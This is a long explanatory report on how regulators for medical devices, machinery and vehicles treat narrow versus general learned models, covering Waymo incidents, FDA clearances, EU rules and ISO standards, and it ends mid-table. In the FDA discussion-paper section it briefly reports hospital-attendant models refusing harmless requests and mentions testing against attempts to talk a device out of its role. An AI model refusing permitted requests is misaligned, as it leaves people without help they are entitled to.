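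These incidents bear on the argument for broad pretraining because they required the car to interpret cones and signs. A closed lane may be physically empty, so detecting obstacles is not enough, much as in Waymo's example of the burning vehicle. In August, the company had named police hand signals as a case where its vision-language model is crucial, but three months later it recalled every car over hand signals. Including a generalist was evidently not enough to prevent the errors, and the checking layer did not prevent them either. The published accounts don't show whether the vision-language model misread the scenes, whether the planner gave the model's output too little weight, or whether the knowledge was lost in distillation.

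The three cars on Route 101 also illustrate how cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place. Human drivers mostly don't pose this risk, but fleets do, whether their models are narrow or general. The risk may not show up in an average crash rate until an unusual situation affects many cars at once.

### Why fleet records cannot rank the models

Any difference in crash rates between Waymo and a company whose cars use a different kind of model would depend on much more than the model. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras and Wayve aims to do without such maps. Waymo's cars can also request help from a person at a remote centre in confusing situations. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars in Waymo's data drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

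Location alone can change how a driverless fleet compares with local human drivers. A fleet with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 90% lower than local drivers' in San Francisco, but 66% lower in Phoenix.

Waymo pools 271.3 million miles from many versions of its software and hardware because smaller groups would give less certain results. It had driven "well over 100 million" miles when it described its foundation model in December 2025, so a large share of the record is older than that description. Companies seldom publish which backbone, training data or teacher model they used for each release, so outsiders can't match a change in the crash rate to a change in any of these.

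A fair test would put a narrow model and a fine-tuned generalist into identical cars and assign them to trips at random. It would need a great many trips. If the two models have λ₁ and λ₂ injury crashes per million miles, the distance each must drive, in millions of miles, is roughly:

T = 7.84 · (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one model had Waymo's rate of 0.67 and the other had half that rate, each would have to drive about 70 million miles. If the second model's rate were only 20% lower, each would need about 530 million miles, and together they would drive nearly four times the distance in Waymo's record.

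A simulator could test both models far sooner on identical hazards, including closed lanes and police signals, which injury statistics miss. The results would still need checking on the road. Peng's team found almost no correlation between simulated and real rates of rule-breaking on a robot arm.

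## How medical device regulators treat narrow and general models

Medical regulators must judge most higher-risk devices before hospitals can buy them, so they cannot wait for a safety record like Waymo's. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a finished device for a stated use, not the AI model by itself, so a company can build a device for a narrow use on top of a general model.

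### From intended use to a decision

A maker starts by stating the device's intended use: what it is for, on whom and by whom. The intended use and the risk of harm determine the device's class, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). Most Class I devices need no review before sale. The others usually take one of three routes:

| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show |
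|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device, called the predicate |
| De Novo classification | The device is new in kind but of low or moderate risk | That general rules and special controls make it reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials |

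In a 510(k) review, FDA staff work through roughly these steps:

1. They check that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. If it doesn't, the two are not equivalent.
2. They compare the technology. If it is the same, the devices are equivalent.
3. If it differs, they ask whether the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If so, the maker needs another route.
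4. If not, they check whether the maker's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A successful De Novo request creates a new category, and later devices can use the first one as a predicate.

This procedure suits a narrow function. To test software that flags appendicitis, a company can collect scans, have radiologists agree on the right answers and set a pass mark in advance. Nobody could draw up such a test set for a robot that accepts any spoken instruction. A robot with an open text input could also fail the third step, because a predicate device with a few buttons does not raise questions such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. If the company removes the text input and claims a single function, reviewers may have no new questions, even if the device still contains a web-trained backbone.

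### Changes after clearance

A device maker normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But if the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as part of the original submission, the maker can carry out the future changes described in the plan without applying again. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of each change, a protocol for testing it and an assessment of its effects.

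The FDA accepted the first of these plans around 2020, several years before Congress wrote them into law, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency's policy on generative AI could emerge in the same way, through individual decisions before any formal guidance.

A maker of narrow models could write a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) fairly easily. It might propose to add demonstrations from new wound types, retrain the policy and release it only if it passes a fixed set of tests. A new version of somebody else's backbone is harder to plan for, because the device maker doesn't know in advance what will change. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes this as a tension between PCCPs and generative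 systems. But if a company freezes its copy of a generalist and fine-tunes it only on new task data, its plan could be much like one for a narrow model.

### A backbone as software of unknown provenance

Medical software contains a great deal of code that its maker did not write, such as operating systems and machine-learning libraries. IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software, classes such code as software of unknown provenance (SOUP). This category covers generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate development records. A web-trained backbone like π0's seems to fit the first description.

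The standard allows SOUP. Where a software failure could injure someone, the device maker has to:

- record each component's name, supplier and exact version
- specify what the component must do and how well
- specify the hardware and software it needs to run
- review the supplier's published list of known faults, if there is one
- consider how its failure could lead to harm, and control that risk
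- assess the effects of any change to it

These duties work well for a database but less well for a backbone. A database has a defined function, and its supplier can list the bugs in each version. No supplier can list every image that a vision-language model will misread, and "produces useful features for suturing" is too vague to be a specification. Most suppliers' components also stay unchanged after delivery, but the suturing team fine-tuned all of π0's weights, so the supplier's tests no longer applied to the model on the robot. The device maker would have to rely mainly on tests of the finished policy.

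Narrow models need some of the same paperwork as general ones. ACT runs on general-purpose software libraries, and many narrow policies have a pretrained image encoder. With a general model, however, more of the device's behaviour could come from a component whose training the maker did not control.

### The public record of five clearances

Aidoc, an Israeli company, sells software that checks CT scans and alerts hospital staff to urgent ones. It has a foundation model called CARE. UpDoc, a Californian company, sells an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The public files on five of the two companies' clearances disclose very little about the models inside:

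| Device | Cleared | Description of the model | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc, rib fractures (K243548) | December 2024 | "Artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images" | 308 cases |
| Aidoc, aortic dissection (K251406) | May 2025 | The same words | 509 cases |
| UpDoc (K253281) | December 2025 | None; names a "Conversation Service" | Software, security and usability tests |
| Aidoc, 11 findings (K252970) | January 2026 | Locked algorithm, fine-tuned from a foundation model | 280 cases per finding |
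| Aidoc, 4 findings (K253578) | March 2026 | The same description | 280 cases per finding |

Makers write these public 510(k) summaries themselves, and the FDA publishes them. The full submissions are confidential, so reviewers may have seen far more.

### Aidoc's foundation model

Aidoc has promoted its rib-fracture tool as the first cleared device built on CARE, but the summary the FDA published doesn't mention a foundation model. Aidoc wrote that the tool was identical in most aspects to its earlier rib-fracture product and differed mostly in "changes in algorithm training process" and performance. If Aidoc's announcement is right, its move to a foundation model appears in the public record only as a change in training. The tool went through a Special 510(k), a shorter review for certain changes to a maker's own device, and the FDA cleared it in 26 days without a PCCP.

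The same thing happened with Aidoc's aortic-dissection device. In the summary published by the FDA (2025), Aidoc again described an "algorithm with database of images". Less than a year later, it used that device as the predicate for two broader tools, and the new summaries described the predicate as "fine tuned from a foundation model". A search of the public files in 2025 for devices built on foundation models would have missed it.

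The FDA (2026) cleared the first of the broader tools on 7 January. It looks for 11 conditions, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and injuries to the liver and spleen. Aidoc argued that its technology matched the predicate's because both devices had modules fine-tuned from a locked foundation model, one that does not keep learning during use. The summary does not give that model's size, design or pretraining data.

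Aidoc tested each condition separately, on 1,769 different scans from six US sites, with three senior radiologists deciding the correct answers. The tool detected between 94% and 99.3% of true cases, depending on the condition, and correctly passed over 95.7% to 99.3% of the others. These are good results for each condition, but the summary gives no false-alarm rate for the tool as a whole. If errors on the 11 conditions were independent, the chance that a scan with none of them would trigger at least one false alarm is:

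1 − (0.985 × 0.957 × 0.978 × … × 0.964) ≈ 0.24

That is nearly one scan in four. The real rate could be quite different, because the errors may coincide and ordinary hospital scans differ from the test set. The calculation shows how a broad device can pass a series of narrow tests without anyone reporting its combined behaviour. The same problem would arise for a surgical robot with 11 separately tested skills.

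The summary's conclusion refers to "incidental pulmonary embolism", a condition that neither the new tool nor its predicate is designed to detect. The same phrase appears in the rib-fracture summary, so Aidoc probably carried it over from an older submission.

The FDA cleared the second tool in March. It covers four more conditions, including a collapsed lung and a large aortic aneurysm. Its description of the foundation model is no more detailed than the first tool's.

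These clearances are a precedent for using a general backbone in a device with a narrow claim, but a weak one for robots. Aidoc's tools can only flag scans, and every scan stays in the radiologist's normal queue. Any unwanted behaviour from pretraining could appear only as a wrong or missing flag, which the tests would count as an ordinary error. A robot arm can go wrong in many more ways, and nobody else repeats its work from the start.

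### UpDoc's conversational agent

UpDoc's patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing or talking to an app, which replies with their next insulin dose based on rules a doctor set beforehand. The FDA classed the app as a drug-dose calculator, under a regulation originally written for lung-function calculators. Its predicate, d-Nav, also calculates insulin doses but has no voice or chat. UpDoc listed the conversational interface as one of the main differences and reported no clinical testing in the summary published by the FDA (2025).

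Neither UpDoc's summary nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, written by agency staff, mentions a language model. The description of the device as using one comes from UpDoc, which in June 2026 announced clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. The law firm McGuireWoods connects the announcement to the December 2025 decision. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, treated that connection as an assumption because a newer clearance might not yet have appeared in the database. It also noted 2024 press reports that UpDoc used several models, including GPT-4.

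Accounts therefore conflict on whether the FDA has cleared any generative device. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported after August 2026 that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". Both accounts could be right if a language model handles UpDoc's conversation while ordinary code performs the regulated calculation. Earlier statements that no generative device exists may predate December 2025, though even a later writer would not have learned otherwise from the public files.

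The decision summary supports that division of labour. UpDoc's PCCP lets it change default settings, add new insulins, support carbohydrate counting, offer other languages and collect data in new ways. Every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. All automated tests must pass, and imported data must match manually entered values exactly. The plan does not list changing the language model as a permitted change.

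Innolitics points out that the main risk from a language model in this design would be extracting the wrong facts. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the deterministic code will calculate the dose from the wrong number. Confirming each value with the patient would catch many such errors.

A surgical robot could copy part of the design by using a language model only to choose from a fixed menu of commands, but a learned policy would still carry them out. It is reasonable to require a 100% pass rate from dosing code, but GR00T-H, which finished 5 of 20 sutures, could not meet that standard. Limiting the language model to choosing commands therefore addresses harmful instructions better than uncertain movements.

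### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a 30-page paper with 26 questions about generative AI devices. According to the web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The page also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

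In its discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, the FDA suggests rating the risk of each function by how directly it leads to action and how serious an error would be. The first scale runs from general information to specific advice, action under a clinician's supervision, and full autonomy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's examples place advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the bottom for risk, and rank autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

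A robot that sutures under supervision would rank high on both scales, and equally high whether it ran ACT or π0. The approach therefore gives no automatic advantage to narrow models. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the approach to the standard method of medical risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how the ratings would correspond to Classes I, II and III.

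It is unclear whether the paper would apply to robot policies. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the paper's definition of generative AI, which covers models that produce synthetic images, video, audio, text and "other digital content". π0 generates its movements from random noise, but a list of joint positions is not obviously "digital content". If it is, narrow models could fall under the definition too, because Diffusion Policy also starts from noise and Zhao's team trained ACT as a conditional variational autoencoder, a kind of generative model.

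The FDA's approach to testing before sale borrows from the way medicine assesses doctors. Examiners test medical students on a range of skills, not on every patient they might meet, and supervisors then watch the students at work. The paper proposes ten areas for the first stage, which it calls benchmarking. Three cover safety, four cover clinical skill, two cover reliability across conditions and patient groups, and one covers the ability to carry out multi-step tasks. The maker would test the complete device, "and not the foundation model standing alone".

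Some of these areas match problems found in robots. One covers attempts to talk a device out of its permitted role and also counts excessive refusal as a failure, which would have caught the hospital-attendant models that refused harmless requests. Another covers rewordings and repeated runs, and a third covers human checkpoints before irreversible actions. None of the ten covers force on tissue or accuracy of movement. The FDA would choose areas according to a device's use and risk, so a suturing robot that accepts no text could presumably skip the conversation tests, whether it uses a narrow model or a generalist with its text input sealed off.

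Lenz argues that the two-stage approach is essentially a new name for verification and validation, which device makers already do. She also says that acceptance criteria should come from a device's design requirements, but that the paper doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take any of five forms:

- running the device on past patients' data
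- running it alongside normal care with its outputs hidden
- testing it with actors who play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases
- conducting a prospective clinical study

The hidden-output method would be attractive for surgery because it puts no patient at risk. A policy could run during an operation and predict the surgeon's next movement. But the surgeon would remain in control, so this method, like tests on driving recordings, could not reveal how the policy's errors compound.

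### Monitoring and other companies' models

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A maker could repeat the benchmark tests periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to companies that would save money under such a policy, strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of a model at one moment, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Lenz reports that the agency has offered similar trades before but been reluctant to follow through.

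Monitoring makes more sense for a chatbot than for a surgical robot, because a clinician who reviews the chatbot's answers may catch a bad one before a patient acts on it. If a robot tears a vessel, the review comes after the injury. Monitoring is better suited to gradual wear, which apparently caused ACT to fail in the second suturing trial, because a weekly test on a practice pad might reveal the wear before the next operation.

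For devices built on another company's model, the paper suggests a voluntary, confidential file. The model's developer would give the FDA details such as its architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, safeguards and commitments to announce updates. With permission, device makers could then refer to the file without seeing it. If NVIDIA filed one for GR00T-H, several robot companies could refer to it. The file would not authorise the model for any medical purpose, and each company would still have to prove that its own device was safe.

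A voluntary file would help the regulator more than the device maker, who might still not know what was in the backbone's training data. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and such a file does little to change that.

A model on a supplier's server can also change without the device maker's knowledge, so the FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could detect this. Innolitics recommends agreeing with the supplier on a fixed version and advance notice of changes. The supplier cannot remotely alter weights stored on the robot, whether the model is π0 or ACT, but it can change a cloud language model that plans from the robot's camera images.

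The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants them refined, and warns that a poorly calibrated system could delay useful products. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that these companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. With a fine-tuned generalist, responsibility could be divided between the device maker and the backbone's developer, but the FDA's proposal would assign it to the device maker.

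### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the purpose the maker states for a device. Independent organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency, assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Software that controls a device is in the same risk class as the device. Equipment that both diagnoses and treats, such as an automated defibrillator, is in the highest class if its own diagnosis largely determines the treatment. A robot that uses its camera images to decide where to cut might be in that class too, whether its model is narrow or general.

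The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. Makers will have to manage the quality of their training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and demonstrate accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to start for these devices in August 2027, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply.

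The EU AI Act's data duties will be easier to meet for a policy trained on 1,890 suturing demonstrations than for one that began with billions of web images. But the Act also helps device makers by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. US law has no such requirement, and the files the FDA has proposed would be voluntary. Some open models are exempt from the Act's requirement, and under the European Commission's guidelines a model normally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than about 10²³ calculations. A backbone as small as π0's may not meet that threshold.

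The Act also has a limited counterpart to the PCCP. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not require a new one.

### Recalls and injuries

A device with a narrow purpose and a regulator's clearance can still fail. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were involved in 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

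Nearly all of those 950 devices were probably narrow, since the sample ends just before Aidoc's rib-fracture clearance. The study therefore can't show whether general models would do better or worse. Some recalls may also have had causes unrelated to AI, such as a faulty cable or a display error.

In February 2026, Reuters reported on TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and injuries since the maker added AI to the system in 2021, compared with a handful before. Some patients had suffered strokes or leaks of fluid from around the brain. These reports are unverified and do not establish that the AI was responsible, and the company that now owns TruDi denies a connection. More use of the system could also produce more reports. TruDi does not move instruments itself, but its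 software could still harm a patient by misleading the surgeon.

### Robots that move by themselves

Surgical robots with some autonomy are already on the market. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, identified 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. It placed 86% at Level 1 and 6% at Level 3, where the robot can propose a plan and carry it out once the surgeon approves. Level 3 is somewhat more autonomy than Nelson's team describes in current clinical use.

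A robot can be autonomous without a learned policy. For example, it can use conventional control software to mill bone along a path that a surgeon has approved from a scan, and engineers can check the path before milling starts. The FDA recognised only two of the 49 robots as having any machine-learning functions, though more were advertised as having them. Machine learning in a surgical robot may also be used only to outline an organ on a scan, rather than to control how the needle moves.

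Public records don't show whether the FDA has authorised a surgical robot that moves its instruments with a policy learned from demonstrations. No example is well known, and the systems in the suturing and gallbladder trials are still research projects. But the FDA's public summaries can omit how a company trained its model, as they did for Aidoc's first clearances, so a search of the public files could not rule out such a robot.

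A company that wanted to sell a robot that places stitches by itself would probably struggle to use a 510(k). The da Vinci system reached the market that way in 2000, but as a tool under a surgeon's direct control. An autonomous robot divides the work between surgeon and machine differently, which raises different questions, such as how the robot detects that it has failed and how quickly a surgeon can take over. Reviewers would have to ask these questions about both ACT and GR00T-H. The company would probably need a De Novo request or premarket approval, with evidence from patients or a close substitute for them. Neither trial in the suturing comparison has produced such evidence.

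## How vehicles and industrial machines are certified

A surgical robot's policy moves the instrument that could injure the patient, so regulators have to judge the policy along with the rest of the robot. A factory can often avoid having its robot's policy judged by fitting a separate device that stops the arm when someone comes close. Cars have no equivalent device, so their makers have to argue that the driving itself is safe.

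### Risk assessment and safety functions

In the European Union, the makers of most machines assess their own products. From 20 January 2027, they will do so under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive. The maker has to:

1. set the limits of the machine, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse
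2. identify the hazards
3. estimate each risk from the severity and probability of injury
4. decide which risks need reducing
5. design the hazard out or, failing that, add protective measures and warn users about the remaining risk

Many protective measures depend on safety functions, such as a stop that triggers when someone opens a gate. ISO 13849, a standard for the control systems behind these functions, grades their reliability by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives some of the default levels in the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. The last column adds the corresponding limits from ISO 13849:

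| Safety function | Default level | Dangerous failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop, triggered by a device such as a scanner | PL d | Fewer than 1 per million hours |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | PL d | Fewer than 1 per million hours |
| Emergency stop, usually a red button | PL c | Fewer than 3 per million hours |

The previous edition required PL d for safety functions in general. Designers can now depart from the defaults if they do a fuller risk assessment, and robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only PL b.

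No company could show by testing alone that a learned policy meets PL d. Even if the policy never failed, 95% confidence would require a test of:

T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million hours

That is about 340 years for one robot. Engineers instead calculate a scanner's failure rate from component data and how well its circuits detect their own faults. No comparable data exist on how often a neural network misreads a scene, whether the network is ACT or π0.

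### Self-evolving safety components

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The European Union says this is because such systems are dependent on data, opaque and autonomous. Once such a component has passed, a company can build it into a machine without having the component assessed again.

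The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that continue to learn in use. The preamble gives this reading some support because it exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", which arguably describes a frozen network. But Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads the term to include frozen networks and models adapted from foundation models. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* uses a similar working definition and gives the example of a camera that detects people near a robot. Both organisations sell assessments, so a broad reading would bring them business. The European Commission's guide may settle the question, but its editors had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions in October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery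 Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

Under either reading, the same rules apply to a camera that runs a small network trained from scratch and to one with a web-trained backbone. A policy that only picks parts performs no safety function, so it needs no outside assessment on this ground.

A robot arm run by a generalist model could still face another requirement, which says that the control system of a self-evolving machine with some autonomy must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A safety controller can keep the arm within its space by cutting power at the boundary, but it cannot detect whether the arm is doing the right task. In the Toyota trials, the generalist often handled the wrong object before fine-tuning and sometimes did so afterwards. If the rule is read broadly, the arm's maker would need evidence that such errors cannot create a hazard.

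### The AI Act amendment

The 2026 amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties for medical devices also removed machinery from the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on risk management, training data, logs, human oversight and robustness. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

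EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that rules designed for AI will no longer cover AI that protects workers. How much protection workers lose will depend on what the Commission writes. For up to 18 months, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the new AI requirements.

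The provisions that the Commission must carry over do not include Article 25 of the AI Act, which covers companies that build high-risk systems from other companies' AI. This omission matters particularly for generalists. In some cases, Article 25 requires the original supplier to hand over documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it has ruled out high-risk uses. Without that requirement, a robot maker might have to obtain this information by contract, or rely on the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which may not cover a backbone as small as π0's.

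Many picking robots may fall outside the new requirements. The amended Act treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, which could include a policy whose failure makes a robot drop heavy parts. But a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment, and an ordinary robot cell usually doesn't.

### A generalist beside a worker

Suppose a fine-tuned π0 controls an arm that picks metal castings from a bin while a worker packs boxes nearby. A laser scanner monitors the floor around the arm. A separate safety controller limits the arm to 1 metre per second and stops it if anyone comes too close. Together, the scanner, the controller and the circuit that stops the motors meet PL d.

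The engineer who installs the cell has to set the distance at which the arm stops. In simplified form, the calculation is:

S = v·(t₁ + t₂) + u·t₁ + b + c

Here v is a person's walking speed, which the standards take as 1.6 m/s, and u is the arm's speed limit. The system takes t₁ to react and the arm takes t₂ to stop, covering a distance b as it brakes. The allowance c covers a person's reach and measurement errors. With plausible values of 0.1 and 0.4 seconds, 0.2 metres of braking and an allowance of 0.95 metres:

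S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.95 = 2.05 metres

None of these numbers describes π0, so the engineer could replace it with ACT or a newer generalist and keep the same calculation. If the policy swung the arm towards the worker, the controller would limit the arm's speed and the scanner would still trigger the stop.

This independence holds only if the engineer allows for everything the policy might do. An arm that picks up two castings instead of one may take longer to stop, so the engineer should measure the stopping distance with the heaviest load the gripper can lift, even if the policy is supposed to lift less.

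Other claims about the cell still depend on the model:

| Claim | Is evidence about the learned model needed? |
|---|---|
| The arm stops before a person reaches it | No, if the stopping test covers the heaviest possible load |
| The arm stays within its speed limit and its zone | No, if the safety controller enforces both |
| The arm does not restart while someone is close | No, if the safety controller blocks the restart |
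| A dropped or thrown part hits nobody | Yes, unless distance or a screen protects people |
| The robot handles only the right parts | Yes, if a wrong part could injure someone and no later check would catch it |
| The arm does not crush a battery or knock over a chemical | Yes, unless such objects cannot enter the cell |

The Machinery Regulation requires that no piece held by a machine fall or be ejected. In this cell, distance provides much of the protection. A casting released at 1 m/s from a height of 1.2 metres would land about half a metre away, well inside the 2-metre zone, though it might then bounce or roll.

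If the worker has to reach into the same bin, the scanner would keep stopping the arm. ISO 10218 also allows the robot to touch people, as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits. The model then matters much more, because the way it grips a part affects the pressure on the worker. A policy that grips a casting with its sharp edge outwards could exceed the limit at a speed that would be safe with an empty gripper. A dropped part could also land on the worker's hand.

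This kind of scanner detects people but doesn't detect punctured batteries. Such hazards require evidence from tests like *HazardArena* or a second safeguard, such as a check on what enters the bin. A narrow model trained on castings might damage a battery as easily as π0. But π0 may also accept text, so its maker would have to block the text input or test what the robot does with other instructions.

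A robot arm that stops halfway through a pick may have to resume from a position that is rare in its training data, and unfamiliar starting poses caused some of the worst failures in LIBERO-Plus. The revised ISO 10218 requires that a normal stop not accidentally release the load, but the engineer also has to test how the policy behaves when work resumes.

### Why surgery and driving differ

The scanner protects people because the arm doesn't need to touch them and is usually harmless once it stops. A surgical robot has to touch the patient throughout the operation, and stopping partway can itself cause injury. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes medical robots from the industrial standard. A separate controller can still limit a surgical instrument's force or keep it out of a forbidden region. But a stitch can be badly placed without exceeding either limit, so the maker needs evidence about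 the policy itself, whether it uses ACT or GR00T-H.

A car can't simply cut its power either. Braking firmly at 6 m/s² from 100 km/h, it would take nearly 5 seconds and 64 metres to stop, and might then be standing in a lane of fast traffic. To reach a safer place, it has to find the hard shoulder, judge the gaps between other vehicles and steer. A backup system that can do this needs many of the same skills as the main one.

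### Faults, misjudgements and AI errors

Carmakers use several standards together because driving can go wrong in different ways. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a short circuit or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by severity (S, from 1 to 3), exposure (E, from 1 to 4) and controllability (C, from 1 to 3, where 3 means that people can hardly prevent the harm). For these ratings, the standard's table amounts to a sum:

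S + E + C = 7, 8, 9 or 10 gives level A, B, C or D

Level D requires the most rigorous development. Suppose sudden braking on a motorway rates S = 3 and E = 4. If an attentive driver could usually prevent a crash (C = 2), the total is 9, which is level C. Without a driver, C rises to 3 and the hazard moves to level D. The rating depends on what the car could do to people, whatever kind of model it uses.

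A network that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may have no fault in this sense, because every chip and line of code can be working as intended. ISO 21448 covers such hazards. Engineers look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual arrangement of cones, and try to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. Waymo's freeway incidents seem to involve this kind of hazard, since the published accounts describe cars responding wrongly to cones and signals, not parts breaking. Broad pretraining could help if it prepared a car for scenarios that nobody listed, but the company would have to show this benefit in tests.

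ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and addresses training data in the most detail. Under it, developers specify what a dataset must contain, collect and label the data, check them against the specification and maintain them after release. A carmaker can do this for its own driving recordings but would struggle to do it for the web images used to train a backbone. It could still test how the finished model behaves.

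### Safety cases and operational design domains

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It doesn't set a pass mark for driving performance. The company makes a claim, explains why it should hold and supplies evidence. An independent assessor then looks for gaps.

A simplified example might begin with the claim that a car is acceptably safe on the freeways around Phoenix. One supporting claim would be that the car stays out of closed lanes, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The company should also decide in advance what would undermine that supporting claim. After Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes, a good average crash rate would not have been enough to support the claim.

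Every safety case depends on an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate. When Waymo suspended freeway rides but kept driving on surface streets, it reduced this domain without needing a different kind of model. A generalist can therefore have a very small domain. A small domain also helps the makers of a narrow model, who need data for fewer conditions. However, the car must recognise when it is about to leave the domain, and a sudden flood or an unmarked road closure may be unlike anything in a narrow model's training data.

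UL 4600 would require a carmaker to argue that a pretrained backbone from another company is fit for use in its car. The supplier's general test scores would be weak evidence, because they don't come from that car or its operating conditions.

### UN and US rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation has two versions because countries approve cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The Global Technical Regulation is a model that other countries, including the United States, can write into their own law.

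Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, and any simulator they use must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). They must also submit a safety case, test the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report on its performance after release. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules do not reduce this to a single measure of performance. Two authorities could therefore reach different conclusions from similar evidence.

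The rules are also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists remote assistance and a common way to describe operational design domains among the open issues. A follow-up group is due to discuss the safety-case provisions in The Hague from 7 to 11 December. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they should not count as definitive validation of the technology.

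In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, without government approval before sale. These standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags, and none yet sets how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA can order a recall after sale, and states can restrict driverless operation, as California did on freeways. In January, the US representative said the country intended to publish the draft global rules for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). American carmakers would have to follow those rules only if NHTSA turned them into a federal standard.

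### Whether the rules favour either kind of model

None of these rules prefers a narrow model or a generalist by name, and they differ widely in how much they require about training data:

| Rule or standard | Training data | Pretrained backbone |
|---|---|---|
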